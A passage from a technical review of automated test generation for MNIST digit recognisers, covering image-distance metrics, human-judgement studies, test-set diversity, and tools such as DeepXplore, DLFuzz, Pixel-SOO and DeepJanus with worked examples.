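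SSIM was designed to measure the loss of quality in compressed photographs, and it works poorly on MNIST's black background. With the usual C₁ of 0.0001, the grey veil lowers the score of an all-black patch from 1 to about 0.002, because the mean rises from 0 to 0.2. A 7-by-7 patch crossed by a two-pixel stroke still scores about 0.85 under the same veil. Erasing part of the 8 has a more local effect. If the 16 erased pixels form two 2-by-4 blocks, at least two-thirds of the 484 patches contain none of them and score exactly 1, so the average can stay fairly high even though the digit has changed.

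Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) feeds two images through a neural network trained on photographs, rescales the activations at each position, and adds up their weighted squared differences over several layers. Its makers fitted the weights to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. LPIPS relies on features learned from photographs, which may not include those that distinguish a 3 from an 8. The network also takes colour images as input, so a tester has to copy the grey digit into three colour channels.

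### Latent vectors and measured traits

A search through a generative model can measure distance as the Euclidean distance between two latent vectors, before generating any image. This is quick, and a small step usually gives a similar digit. But steps of equal length don't always change the image by the same amount. One might thicken a stroke slightly, while another elsewhere in the latent space might turn a 4 into a 9. The distances are also meaningful only within the model that produced the vectors.

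*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) describes Mimicry, a generator that blends the latent vectors of two digits. Each candidate solution is a list of blending weights. To encourage novelty, Mimicry compares these lists rather than the images, so two quite different lists could still produce nearly identical images.

The distance can instead use visible traits, such as stroke thickness and slant. A program measures these traits, scales them to comparable ranges, and compares the resulting numbers. DeepHyperion does this with the cells of a feature map. A trait distance is easy to explain, and shifting a stroke does not affect it if position is not one of the traits. However, it leaves out everything the tester did not choose to measure, so a 3 and an 8 with equal thickness and slant have a distance of zero if those are the only traits measured.

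### Do these distances match human judgement?

An attacker may want to know whether people notice a change to an image at all, while a tester mainly needs to know whether they still read the same digit. Goodfellow argues that the second question matters more for measuring robustness. The aim is to apply a known label to as many new images as possible, including visibly altered ones, and limits on distance are an easier substitute for asking people which digit they see.

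Sharif and colleagues tested this substitute on MNIST with 201 participants. One group labelled 75 unaltered digits and got 95% right. Another group saw versions that an automatic attack had altered to fool a network, changing about 4.9% of the pixels, and got 97% right. For a third group, one of the researchers had edited the digits by hand to mislead both people and the network. These edits changed 4.5% of the pixels, or about 35 per image, yet people gave the original label only 3% of the time. They were also confident in their answers, averaging 4.19 on a five-point scale.

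The 3% figure is little evidence about typical attacks, because the editor was trying to change the digits. It does show that a small L0 distance does not guarantee that an image keeps its label. A search that lowers the confidence margin under an L0 limit can also produce images in which the digit itself has changed.

Sharif and colleagues ran similar experiments for L2 and L∞ on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They held the distance fixed and used SSIM to arrange the changes so that the image looked either more or less similar to the original. At an L2 distance of 6, people labelled 89% of the high-SSIM images correctly but only 57% of the low-SSIM ones. At an L∞ distance of 0.1, the figures were 79% and 36%. SSIM therefore helped predict legibility among images at the same pixel distance.

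SSIM can also misjudge similarity. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of 0.89 between pictures of two different animals, but only 0.77 between one of those pictures and a noisy copy of itself. For a picture of a horse that was only moved and rotated slightly, SSIM fell to 0.36. They also warn that combining measures does not automatically help. Requiring two distances to be small at once still excludes every harmless image that either distance wrongly rejects.

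Pixel distances also do badly at predicting whether people notice a change, which is a stricter test. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) asked people to increase a change to a photograph until they could just see it, and analysed the answers of the 42 participants who passed the attention checks. On a picture of a cat, one change altered 288 colour values scattered at random and another altered 288 values around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered change at a strength of 62 and the one around the eyes at 37. If people judged by an Lp distance, they would have noticed both at the same strength, whatever the value of p, because both changes altered the same number of values.

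SSIM and distances between a network's internal activations did not fit the answers either. L3, a distance that hardly anyone uses, came closest. Sen and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 used Lp distances, half of those because earlier papers had done so.

In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), twenty people picked the images most similar to an original from sets of altered traffic signs and CIFAR-10 photographs. Their ranking differed from one based on L1, the sum of all pixel changes. They largely agreed with one another, so inconsistent ideas of similarity are unlikely to explain the difference.

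LPIPS has the best record with photographs. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS, computed with the AlexNet network, and how visible people found various adversarial changes. But LPIPS is itself a neural network and has similar weaknesses to the recognisers being tested. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) describes changes too small for people to see that reverse which of two images such a metric rates as closer to a third. A search that optimises LPIPS directly is particularly at risk, because it may find images that exploit the metric's errors.

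Apart from the L0 experiment, all this evidence comes from photographs and traffic signs, but recent work on MNIST suggests that the same caution applies to digits. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) screened generated images with an SSIM threshold of 0.95 and an L2 threshold of 0.2 before showing them to people. People accepted 11 of 25 MNIST images in the basic set-up and 20 of 25 in the best one. Some of the rejected images may have started from a poor seed, since the seeds were also generated, and staying close to an unreadable seed does not make an image readable.

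Thresholds from one study are also hard to apply in another, because the same name can refer to distances on different scales. A threshold of 0.2 in plain L2 distance would allow one pixel to change by 0.2 if no other pixel changed. If the distance is instead a root mean square over the pixels, 0.2 corresponds to a plain L2 distance of 5.6, as large as that of the grey veil.

### Counting distinct failures

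A run may return a thousand failing images that all expose the same weakness. A common remedy is to keep a new failure only if it is at least a set distance from every failure already kept. The number kept then depends on the distance measure, the threshold and sometimes the order of discovery. Suppose failures A and B are 3 units apart, B and C are also 3 apart, and A and C are 5 apart. With a threshold of 4, a program that finds them in the order A, B, C keeps A and C. If it finds B first, it keeps only B. With a threshold of 2, it keeps all three in any order.

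Using L2 distance can also inflate the failure count. Shifting a failing digit by one pixel may put the copy more than 6 units from the original, so it counts as a new failure even though it has the same unusual shape.

*Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) counts pairs of labels instead of measuring distances between images. A 7 that the recogniser reads as a 1 has the type 7 → 1, and ten digits give 10 × 9 = 90 possible types. This count is easy to reproduce but coarse. A 7 misread as a 1 because it is slanted has the same type as one misread because its top bar is short. The types also don't show whether the expected label is still correct. In the study's comparison of ways to choose tests, distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) covered more types than the newly proposed method, so a measure of unusual activations can help find varied errors.

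### Do diverse test sets reveal more faults?

Searches reward distance between solutions partly on the assumption that a varied test set exposes more faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, tested this assumption. Their most successful measure was geometric diversity. A separate network first turns each image into a vector of features. If the rows of a matrix *V* are the vectors of a test set *S*, its diversity is

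GD(*S*) = det(*V* *V*ᵀ)

The squared volume of the shape that the images' vectors span measures how much the images differ. For two vectors of length 1, it equals 1 − *c*², where *c* is the cosine of the angle between them. Two similar images with a cosine of 0.9 score 0.19, and two dissimilar ones with a cosine of 0.2 score 0.96. Adding a duplicate to any set reduces the volume to zero.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues also needed a way to count faults, since a neural network has no faulty line of code to point to. According to *TopoMap* (2025), they grouped misclassified images into clusters and assumed that each cluster represented one type of fault. Test sets with higher geometric diversity included images from significantly more of these clusters, but did not have higher neuron coverage. The researchers concluded that diversity is a more reliable guide to testing than coverage.

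This is better evidence than there is for neuron coverage, but it depends on the clusters representing real faults. Clustering also relies on a measure of distance between images, so a set that spreads widely through one feature space will tend to reach more clusters in a similar space. *TopoMap* raises a different objection, that diversity measures are specific to one kind of data, and instead divides the inputs into regions by their features.

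Selecting images for diversity alone also wastes effort on easy ones, since a set of very different but neatly written digits may contain no failures. Later methods therefore combine diversity with the recogniser's uncertainty. DeepGD, from the same group, pairs geometric diversity with DeepGini, the uncertainty score. According to *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* (2026), the computation needed for such diversity measures grows substantially with the size of the set. SETS, which needs less computation, first discards the images the model is least uncertain about and then selects a varied set from the rest.

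Diversity may be most useful for estimating how well a model performs, rather than for finding as many errors as possible. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) compares many ways to select tests and recommends diversity-based ones for this kind of estimate, which, unlike a search for errors, needs a representative sample.

In their critique of coverage criteria, Kim and colleagues clustered a full test set and took one image from each cluster. These 40 images covered every cluster, so they received the same diversity score as the full set. But they could expose at most 40 failures, so sets with equal diversity scores can differ greatly in how many errors they reveal.

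### How the choice of metric can decide a comparison

Each distance measure favours some kinds of change, so it can also favour the tools that make them. Riccio and Tonella compared DeepJanus with DLFuzz, which alters pixel values directly, by measuring the average L2 distance, or radius, of each tool's failing images from a 5 in a typeface that resembles handwriting. On the more accurate of two recognisers, the radius was 10.6 for DeepJanus and 9.9 for DLFuzz. The difference was statistically significant, and they concluded that DeepJanus explores more thoroughly.

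L2 distance favours DeepJanus in this comparison. Moving a stroke switches many pixels between black and white, which produces large L2 distances, and DeepJanus already rewards distance between its solutions in the same units. A radius is also a poor measure of variety, because a hundred copies of one distant image would have a large radius. Riccio and Tonella tried other reference images and reached the same conclusions. They acknowledge that the choice of distance is crucial and that they took theirs from earlier studies without tuning it.

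Weißl and colleagues compared DeepJanus with Mimicry on several measures, and on MNIST neither did better on all of them. Mimicry did better on boundary distance, which uses only the recogniser's scores, not the pixels, and measures how far those scores are from an exact tie between two digits. If two scores are 0.55 and 0.45 and the rest are zero, the distance is about 0.07, and if they are 0.9 and 0.1 it is about 0.57. DeepJanus did better on Laplacian variance, which filters the difference between the original and final images to bring out sharp edges and then measures how much the result varies. They point out that this measure is skewed because DeepJanus draws pixels that are almost all black or white, which creates sharp edges whatever the change.

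Human assessors also recognised some digit more often in Mimicry's images (96.5% of cases) than in DeepJanus's (83%), but they saw the original digit in only 46% of cases for Mimicry, against 69% for DeepJanus. Mimicry therefore seems better for testers who want readable borderline digits, and DeepJanus for those who want failures with a trustworthy expected label. The assessors saw only ten images per tool, so one unusual image could shift a score by up to ten percentage points.

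Changing the metric can change which failures a tester examines, even with the same tool. In the TESTNAV experiments on photographs, Arif and colleagues used SSIM and kernel inception distance, which compares the altered and original photographs as two collections. They found 27 best corruption recipes under each metric. Of these, 21 used only one or two types of corruption under SSIM, compared with 11 under kernel inception distance, where most of the others combined three.

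## Searching over pixels

The simplest way to represent a digit for a search is as the image itself, a list of 784 brightness values that a program can change directly. The search can then produce any possible image, including the vast majority that show no digit. Its results therefore depend heavily on how it keeps the images close to handwriting.

### Evolving images without a seed

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched without a seed image or a limit on distance. An image's fitness was a network's score for a digit. The network was a version of LeNet that misclassified 0.94% of MNIST test images. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, stores the best image found for each of the ten digits. It repeatedly picks a stored image at random, mutates it and checks all ten scores. The new image replaces the stored one for any digit on which it scores higher.

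"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" uses two encodings. In the direct encoding, each pixel is a separate number that starts at a random value between 0 and 255. Each pixel initially has a 10% chance of changing in a mutation, and this rate halves every 1,000 generations. The resulting images look like static.

In the indirect encoding, the search evolves a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), which takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its brightness. Its units can apply functions such as a sine wave or a bell curve. A bell curve over the horizontal coordinate makes the image left-right symmetrical, and a sine wave over the vertical coordinate produces repeated bands. Because one mutation can alter the whole pattern, these images contain bars and strokes instead of static.

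With the direct encoding, every run produced an unrecognisable image for each digit with a score of at least 99.99% in fewer than 50 generations. With CPPNs, this took only a few generations. Images labelled 1 tended to have vertical bars, and images labelled 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. Apparently, an image needed only the features that distinguish a digit from the others to score highly.

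Many of these patterns also worked on a second network. Nguyen and colleagues trained two MNIST networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and tested each on images evolved for the other. The two networks gave the same label to 46% of the images, and for 27% both gave that label a score of at least 99%.

To teach the network to recognise these images, Nguyen and colleagues added 6,000 CPPN images to the training set as an eleventh class, retrained the network, and evolved new images against it. They then added 1,000 of the new images and repeated the process until they had trained 15 networks. The median score of the images evolved against the fifteenth network was still 99.15%, although it had dropped to 73% and 76% for two of the earlier networks. Retraining worked much better on ImageNet, where one round cut the median score from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues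 suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from MNIST digits.

None of these images is a valid input, so they do not show how well a recogniser handles unusual handwriting. Later tools start from a real digit and limit how it can change.

### DeepXplore: making networks disagree

*DeepXplore* presents a generator of the same name that needs no labels because it compares several networks trained for the same task. If they label an image differently, at least one must be wrong. The MNIST experiments used LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, with accuracies from 98.3% to 99.0%.

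DeepXplore improves one image at a time by gradient ascent. The gradient gives, for every pixel, the rate at which the objective would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. The search works as follows:

1. Take a seed that all the networks label the same, such as a 5, and pick one network at random to mislead.
2. Pick a neuron that no earlier test has activated.
3. Calculate the objective and its gradient.
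4. Adjust the gradient to allow only the chosen kind of change, and add a multiple of it to the image.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the networks disagree, then store the image and move to the next seed.

The objective combines disagreement with neuron coverage:

objective(*x*) = Σ Fₖ(*x*) − λ₁Fⱼ(*x*) + λ₂fₙ(*x*)

Here Fⱼ is the score for "5" from the network chosen to be misled, the sum adds the scores for "5" from the other networks, and fₙ is the output of the inactive neuron. The main MNIST experiment set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 0.1. Suppose the chosen network starts with a score of 0.97, the other two with 0.99 and 0.98, and the neuron with an output of 0. The objective is then 1.00. After several steps, the chosen network's score might fall to 0.38 and the other two to 0.93 and 0.90, while the neuron's output rises to 0.5. This raises the objective to 1.50. If the chosen network now gives "6"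 a score of 0.55, it disagrees with the other two and the search stops.

The user chooses one of three kinds of change:

- *Light* makes every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount.
- *Occlusion* changes only the pixels inside one small rectangle, which can be anywhere in the image.
- *Blackout* changes several tiny squares and can only darken them, to imitate dirt on a lens.

In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) used DeepXplore to generate occlusion and blackout images from MNIST. An automatic validator rejected more than 90% of the occlusion images but fewer than 1% of the blackout images. This may be because MNIST images have a black background, so blackout can only remove parts of the digit, while occlusion can also draw new marks beside it.

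DeepXplore changed only the lighting of 2,000 seed images and found between 827 and 1,968 images that made the MNIST networks disagree, depending on the network under test. It usually found the first in less than a second on a laptop. It also activated every neuron outside the fully connected layers in less than eight seconds, using nine seeds and counting any output above zero as activation. After that, the coverage term has little effect on the search.

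The *DeepXplore* experiments also compared runs with and without the coverage term. Including it reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%, but increased the average distance between the generated images and their seeds in all three trials. The paper uses this distance to measure diversity. However, these runs could change only the brightness of an image, so a greater distance mainly means that the image became much brighter or darker, which is weak evidence that the failures had different causes.

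The method cannot find a mistake that all the networks share. According to the paper, such mistakes are unlikely because developers usually build their networks independently. However, Nguyen and colleagues found images that fooled both of their networks, which suggests that shared errors may be fairly common among networks trained on the same data, though those images were not recognisable digits.

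DeepXplore also has difficulty finding images on which very similar networks disagree. It needed 616 steps on average to find a disagreement between two LeNet-1 networks whose training sets differed by 100 images out of 60,000. When the training sets differed by one image, it found none within 1,000 steps.

Disagreements between two networks can also help locate faulty training data. In one experiment, the researchers trained two LeNet-5 networks, one on the normal data and one on a copy in which 30% of the 9s were labelled 1. They generated images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1, then used SSIM to find the most similar training images. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images.

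### DLFuzz: small changes for a single network

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, removed the need for several networks. Their tool compares a network's label for the changed image with its label for the original. It also follows a gradient, with the objective

objective(*x*) = (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄) − c + λ(n₁ + … + n₁₀)

where c is the score for the original label, c₁ to c₄ are the next four highest scores, and n₁ to n₁₀ are the outputs of ten neurons chosen to raise coverage. The confidence margin considers only the strongest rival, whereas this objective rewards a change towards any of the four.

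DLFuzz keeps a changed image as a new starting point if it adds enough coverage and stays within a small L2 distance of the original. One digit can therefore lead to several failures. DLFuzz compares each new prediction with the network's own label for the original image, so it would also count a change that corrected an existing mistake as a failure. This should be rare with recognisers that are about 99% accurate.

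Guo and colleagues tried four rules for choosing the neurons, such as picking those that earlier tests had activated often, or picking those activated rarely. All four performed similarly, so the choice of neurons seems to have mattered little.

Guo and colleagues compared DLFuzz with DeepXplore on three MNIST and three ImageNet networks, using 20 images for each. DLFuzz produced 135% to 585% more failing images, with changes that were 80% to 97% smaller. DeepXplore stores at most one image each time it visits a seed, which partly explains the difference in counts. The smaller changes are a clearer advantage, because they make it safer to assume that the original label still applies. Guo and colleagues inspected all 366 failing images and found that none had become something else. They were judging their own tool, but outside assessors in Riccio and Tonella's later study gave similar answers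 for MNIST, seeing the expected digit in 99% of DLFuzz's valid images.

### Pixel-SOO and Pixel-MOO: search without gradients

Differential evolution, a type of evolutionary search, needs only a network's output scores, whereas DeepXplore and DLFuzz need access to its weights and internal activations. Two versions, Pixel-SOO and Pixel-MOO, came from Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2023) presented them in *On the Strengths of Pure Evolutionary Algorithms in Generating Adversarial Examples* and tested both on ImageNet photographs, not MNIST.

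Each candidate is a list of edits to the seed image, and each edit gives a row, a column and a new colour. In a greyscale image, the list (6, 14, 0), (20, 9, 255) would make one pixel black and another white, and leave the other 782 unchanged. A mutation adds edits, deletes one or changes the colours of existing ones, with equal probability. Deletion can remove edits that do not help cause a misclassification.

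To change a colour, the algorithm combines the values of the same pixel in three other candidates:

new value = r₁ + 0.8 × (r₂ − y)

If those values are 120, 200 and 150, the new value is 120 + 0.8 × (200 − 150) = 160. As the differences between candidates shrink, the search takes smaller steps.

Pixel-SOO minimises a single objective. While the network's label is correct, the objective is the gap between the two highest scores. Once the label is wrong, the objective is minus the score for the wrong label. If the scores for the correct and the rival label are 0.46 and 0.44, the value is 0.02. If the two scores swap, the value drops to −0.46, whereas the confidence margin would fall only to −0.02. The search therefore strongly favours candidates that already fail. Pixel-MOO adds a second objective, the number of changed pixels, and keeps the best compromises between the two.

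The experiment used 50 photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, each from a different class, and repeated every search ten times. Each search had a population of 20 and at most 400 generations. The baseline was BMI-FGSM, which uses evolution to estimate the direction of the gradient. These are the results for the network VGG16:

| | BMI-FGSM | Pixel-SOO | Pixel-MOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with at least one success | 11 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
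| Average number of changed pixels | 8,872 | 67 | 54 |
| Average number of generations | 178 | 32 | 90 |

On VGG16, Pixel-SOO succeeded in every run, while Pixel-MOO failed in some runs for 20% of the photographs. Across all five networks, Pixel-MOO changed significantly fewer pixels than Pixel-SOO for more than 60% of the photographs, and significantly more in only one case.

The comparison with BMI-FGSM is less convincing. That method normally uses hundreds of candidates and thousands of iterations, so the small budget put it at a disadvantage. Its code labelled an unaltered photograph of a grey fox as a garbage truck, an error that Bartlett and colleagues think may be due to how it prepares images. Counting changed pixels also favours their tools, because BMI-FGSM makes faint changes to many pixels.

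The pixel counts do not carry over to MNIST either. Fifty-four pixels make up about 0.1% of one of these photographs but 7% of an MNIST image. In Sharif and colleagues' experiment, hand edits to about 35 pixels were enough to make people see a different digit. A version for MNIST would therefore need a stricter limit or a human check.

### What pixel changes can and cannot test

The main argument for pixel-level tests is that their failures are easier to trust. For MNIST, Riccio and Tonella's assessors saw the expected digit in 92% of DeepXplore's valid images, compared with 54% and 58% for two tools that use generative models. A tester with little time for human checks can therefore be more confident that a failure from DeepXplore or DLFuzz is a real mistake.

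However, the images these tools generate stay close to their seeds. A search that starts from an upright 5 with a short top bar is unlikely to reach a slanted 5 with a long one, even if the recogniser misreads every such digit. More seeds would help, but the results would still depend on the handwriting already in the collection.

Many of the changes are also rare in everyday use. The light and blackout changes are partly realistic, since a scanner can make a whole page too dark and dirt can hide part of a stroke. But DeepXplore adjusts each pixel inside an occlusion rectangle according to the gradient, which produces a pattern that ordinary dirt would rarely match.

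An attacker who can submit altered image files needs only one change that works, however unlikely a scanner is to produce it by accident. Nguyen and colleagues similarly suggest that an attacker might use images that show nothing recognisable to deceive a security camera that relies on face recognition.

The severity of the threat depends on the attacker's access. DeepXplore and DLFuzz require access to the network's internals. Pixel-SOO needs only the network's scores, but it averages 32 generations of 20 candidates, or about 640 queries, which an operator might notice. An attacker who can only write on paper has a harder task, because the altered pixels must survive scanning, resizing and centring. A failed search does not prove that the network is safe, since a different search might still find a harmful change.

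### Newer pixel-level work

DeepXplore and DLFuzz are now historical tools. They were tested on MNIST networks with at most 268 neurons, and later studies have used them mainly for comparison. In *Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2024) tested a successor to Pixel-SOO and Pixel-MOO on 150 ImageNet photographs, again leaving out MNIST. They compared five versions of differential evolution. The single-objective version was the fastest and misled the networks most reliably, while a version based on the multi-objective algorithm NSGA-II changed the fewest pixels.

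The most useful addition by Bartlett and colleagues is a clean-up step after the search. The program picks an edited pixel and moves its colour back towards the original in steps of 20%, as long as the network's label remains wrong. If the pixel returns to its original colour, the program deletes the edit. For one photograph of a dog, this reduced the number of changed pixels from 6,098 to 3 in one version of the program and from 16 to 2 in the NSGA-II version. Most of the original edits were therefore unnecessary, so a tester should clean up a failing image before trying to explain it. The researchers did not ask people to check the labels, but they think so few changed pixels are unlikely to hide the object.

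More recently, *SPOOF* (2025) used simple pixel operations to make fooling images, and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) presented an attack for measuring robustness to changes in a few pixels.

*Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) is about estimating the share of small changes that cause a failure, rather than finding individual failures. It compares four ways of sampling changes to CIFAR-10 photographs, where each colour value can move by at most 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. Three of them repeatedly mutate the previous change by a small, medium or large amount, and the fourth draws every change independently. Over 5,000 steps, independent draws came closest to the reference failure rate on all four networks. Successive mutations resemble one another, so a chain of them can spend a long time in a region with unusually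 many or few failures. Independent sampling is therefore better for estimating how common failures are, though a guided search is better for finding particular examples.

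## Searching over stroke shapes

Pixel searches tend to keep the stroke shapes of their seeds. DeepJanus, which Riccio and Tonella presented in 2020, represents a digit as the curves that outline its strokes and searches by moving the points that define those curves. It needs only the recogniser's ten scores.

DeepJanus searches for images at which a recogniser starts to fail. ISO/PAS 21448, a safety standard for assisted and autonomous driving, requires developers to identify unsafe situations and show that they are sufficiently implausible. The equivalent for a digit recogniser is to find how much a digit must change before the recogniser misclassifies it, then check whether anyone would plausibly write the changed digit. Riccio and Tonella call the border of the region of correct behaviour the recogniser's frontier of behaviours, and describe it with frontier pairs, which are two similar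 images of which the recogniser classifies only one correctly. The misclassified image in a pair should be unreadable or look like another digit if the recogniser is good, whereas people should still read many of these images easily if it is poor.

### From pixels to curves and back

DeepJanus converts each seed with Potrace, a program that turns black-and-white images such as scanned logos into smooth, scalable drawings. Selinger (2003), in *Potrace*, describes how it works:

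1. Potrace follows the edges between black and white pixels until it returns to where it started. A typical 5 has one such closed path, a 0 has two (the outside and the hole) and an 8 has three. Potrace can drop very small paths as specks.
2. It replaces each path with a polygon that has as few sides as possible.
3. It turns the polygon into a smooth outline made of Bézier curves, keeping a sharp corner where the angle calls for one.

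A cubic Bézier curve runs from a start point z₀ to an end point z₃. Two control points, z₁ and z₂, pull it to one side or the other:

z(*t*) = (1 − *t*)³z₀ + 3*t*(1 − *t*)²z₁ + 3*t*²(1 − *t*)z₂ + *t*³z₃

As *t* goes from 0 to 1, z(*t*) travels along the curve. Suppose the four points are (8, 6), (10, 4), (14, 4) and (16, 6), in pixels. At *t* = 0.5, their weights are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, so the curve passes through (12, 4.5). If a mutation moves z₁ by 0.6 pixels, from (10, 4) to (10, 3.4), the midpoint moves to (12, 4.275), a shift of only 0.225 pixels. Moving a start or end point by the same distance has a stronger effect, because the curve shifts there by the full 0.6 pixels and the neighbouring curve, which shares the point, bends too.

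In the MNIST experiment, each displacement was between 0.01 and 0.6. If the unit is one pixel, a single mutation is barely visible, and an obvious change of shape takes many mutations. After each mutation, two standard graphics libraries fill the outline and draw it as a 28-by-28 greyscale image for the recogniser.

Potrace traces the edges of the ink rather than the path of the pen, so a mutation moves one side of a stroke and leaves the other in place, making a bulge, a notch or a thinner stretch. Lengthening the top bar of a 5 takes several mutations that happen to move the whole end of the bar outwards. Because the outline consists of smooth curves, the results still resemble handwriting, although Riccio and Tonella expect this only for minor changes.

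The conversion also changes the seed slightly before the search begins. Potrace first turns every pixel black or white using a brightness threshold, a method its manual calls "very crude". Selinger warns that no tracing program works well on very small images, such as 10-point letters on a 75-dpi screen, which are about ten pixels tall. Potrace works better on scanned handwriting, but MNIST digits are at most 20 pixels tall, so some detail is likely to be lost. A tester should therefore run the redrawn seeds through the recogniser before mutating them. Otherwise, an error caused by the redrawing could be mistaken for one caused by an unusual shape.

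### Two fitness functions for each pair

Each candidate solution, or individual, is a pair of digits. DeepJanus creates each pair by copying a seed twice and mutating one copy. Each later mutation picks one member of the pair and moves one randomly chosen point on its outline. If the redrawn image is identical to its parent or the other member, DeepJanus tries again. It uses no crossover, so each individual descends from a single seed.

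The first fitness function measures how different a pair is from those already in the archive and how similar its own two members are. DeepJanus tries to make it as large as possible:

f₁(*x*) = spars(*x*, *A*) − *k* × d(*x*₁, *x*₂)

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two images in pair *x*, d is the L2 distance between two images, and *A* is the archive. The sparseness, spars(*x*, *A*), is the distance from *x* to the nearest pair in the archive. To compare pairs *x* and *y*, DeepJanus matches their members in both possible ways and takes the smaller average:

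dist(*x*, *y*) = min{ [d(*x*₁, *y*₁) + d(*x*₂, *y*₂)] / 2, [d(*x*₁, *y*₂) + d(*x*₂, *y*₁)] / 2 }

Rewarding solutions for being unlike earlier ones is called novelty search. Riccio and Tonella added it because without it the search tended to get stuck and covered only a tiny part of the frontier. They set *k* to 0.1 for MNIST, which makes sparseness count much more than similarity within the pair. Moving a pair one unit further from the archive raises f₁ by 1, while bringing its two members one unit closer together raises it by only 0.1.

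The second fitness function uses the confidence margin M of each image, and DeepJanus tries to make it as small as possible:

f₂(*x*) = M(*x*₁) × M(*x*₂) if this product is positive, and −1 otherwise

While the recogniser classifies both images correctly, both margins are positive, and their product shrinks as either image approaches an error. Once the recogniser misclassifies one of them, the product is negative and f₂ becomes −1, however confident the error is. If it misclassifies both, the product of the two negative margins is positive again and the pair loses its score of −1, so the search stays at the boundary.

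For a worked example, take a pair of 5s with margins of 0.40 and 0.15 that are 1.2 apart. Suppose the nearest pair in the archive is *y*, and the distances to its members are:

| | To *y*₁ | To *y*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| From *x*₁ | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| From *x*₂ before the mutation | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| From *x*₂ after the mutation | 5.3 | 5.6 |

Before the mutation, the two ways of matching give averages of (5.0 + 5.4) / 2 = 5.2 and (5.6 + 5.2) / 2 = 5.4, so the sparseness is 5.2. The fitness values are:

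f₁ = 5.2 − 0.1 × 1.2 = 5.08

f₂ = 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.06

A mutation then moves a point in the second image. Its margin drops to −0.05 and its distance from the first image grows to 1.5. The two averages are now 5.3 and 5.45, so the sparseness is 5.3. The product of the margins is 0.40 × (−0.05) = −0.02, which is negative, so:

f₁ = 5.3 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 5.15

f₂ = −1

The new pair is better than the old one on both measures. It is also a frontier pair, so it can now enter the archive.

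### The archive and the main loop

The archive holds the frontier pairs that DeepJanus returns at the end of the run. A new frontier pair enters if it is more than a set distance from every stored pair. This threshold was 4 in the MNIST experiment, so the pair in the example, at a distance of 5.3, qualifies. If the nearest stored pair is closer than the threshold, the archive keeps whichever of the two pairs has members that are more alike. A later pair at a distance of 3 from the example pair, with members 1.1 apart, would replace it.

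The archive also records what the search has already found. Without this record, a novelty search can drift from one kind of digit to another and back, because each kind looks new compared with the current population. Riccio and Tonella suggest choosing the threshold by measuring the smallest distance within a random set of varied inputs, starting above that value, and adjusting it until the archive has a useful size. A lower threshold gives a larger archive with more similar pairs.

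A threshold of 4 is fairly easy to exceed, since shifting a digit by one pixel can be enough. Two seeds that show almost the same 5 in slightly different positions can each add a pair to the archive, so much of its variety probably comes from the seeds.

The main loop uses NSGA-II, the multi-objective algorithm that also drives TESTNAV. In each generation, DeepJanus does the following:

1. It holds small tournaments between individuals in the population to choose 100 parents. A dominant individual wins. If neither dominates, the one in the less crowded part of the front has the advantage.
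2. It mutates a copy of each winner.
3. It replaces individuals whose seed already has a pair in the archive with new ones made from seeds that have none (repopulation).
4. It evaluates parents and offspring together, updates the archive, and keeps the best 100 individuals for the next generation.

Repopulation prevents a few easy seeds from taking over the run. It stops having any effect once every seed has produced at least one archived pair. Riccio and Tonella's July 2020 preprint describes a different rule, which replaces up to ten of the most dominated individuals regardless of their seed. The preprint and the published paper report the same results, so it is unclear which rule the experiment used. Anyone reproducing the numbers would need to check the released code.

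A full MNIST run has 4,000 generations of 100 offspring, or about 400,000 mutated images. That is 4,000 for each of the 100 seeds, about six times as many as Pixel-SOO needed for a photograph. A tester who can run the recogniser locally can easily test this many images.

### Comparing a strong and a weak network

Riccio and Tonella tested whether they could use frontiers to distinguish a good recogniser from a poor one. They trained the same convolutional network twice on the full MNIST training set, for 12 passes each time. The network reached 99.11% accuracy on the test set with the default learning rate of 1, and 84.34% with a rate of 0.001, which makes each correction to the weights much smaller.

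They ran DeepJanus ten times on each network. Every run started from a new random set of 100 test images of a 5 that the network classified correctly. They measured the size of each frontier by its radius, the average L2 distance of its images from a typeface 5. The outer radius uses the misclassified image from each pair, and the inner radius uses the correctly classified one. A larger radius should mean the network tolerates larger changes before it fails. They also ran DLFuzz from the same starting images.

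To see whether people could read the misclassified images, the researchers ran DeepJanus once for each of the ten digits on each network. They sorted the resulting images by distance from the typeface digit and sampled nine per digit evenly across the range, giving 90 per network. Twenty crowdworkers each saw nine of these images and one easy digit as an attention check. For every image, the crowdworkers chose a digit from 0 to 9 and rated their confidence from −2 (not at all confident) to 2 (very confident).

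| | Stronger network | Weaker network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the test set | 99.11% | 84.34% |
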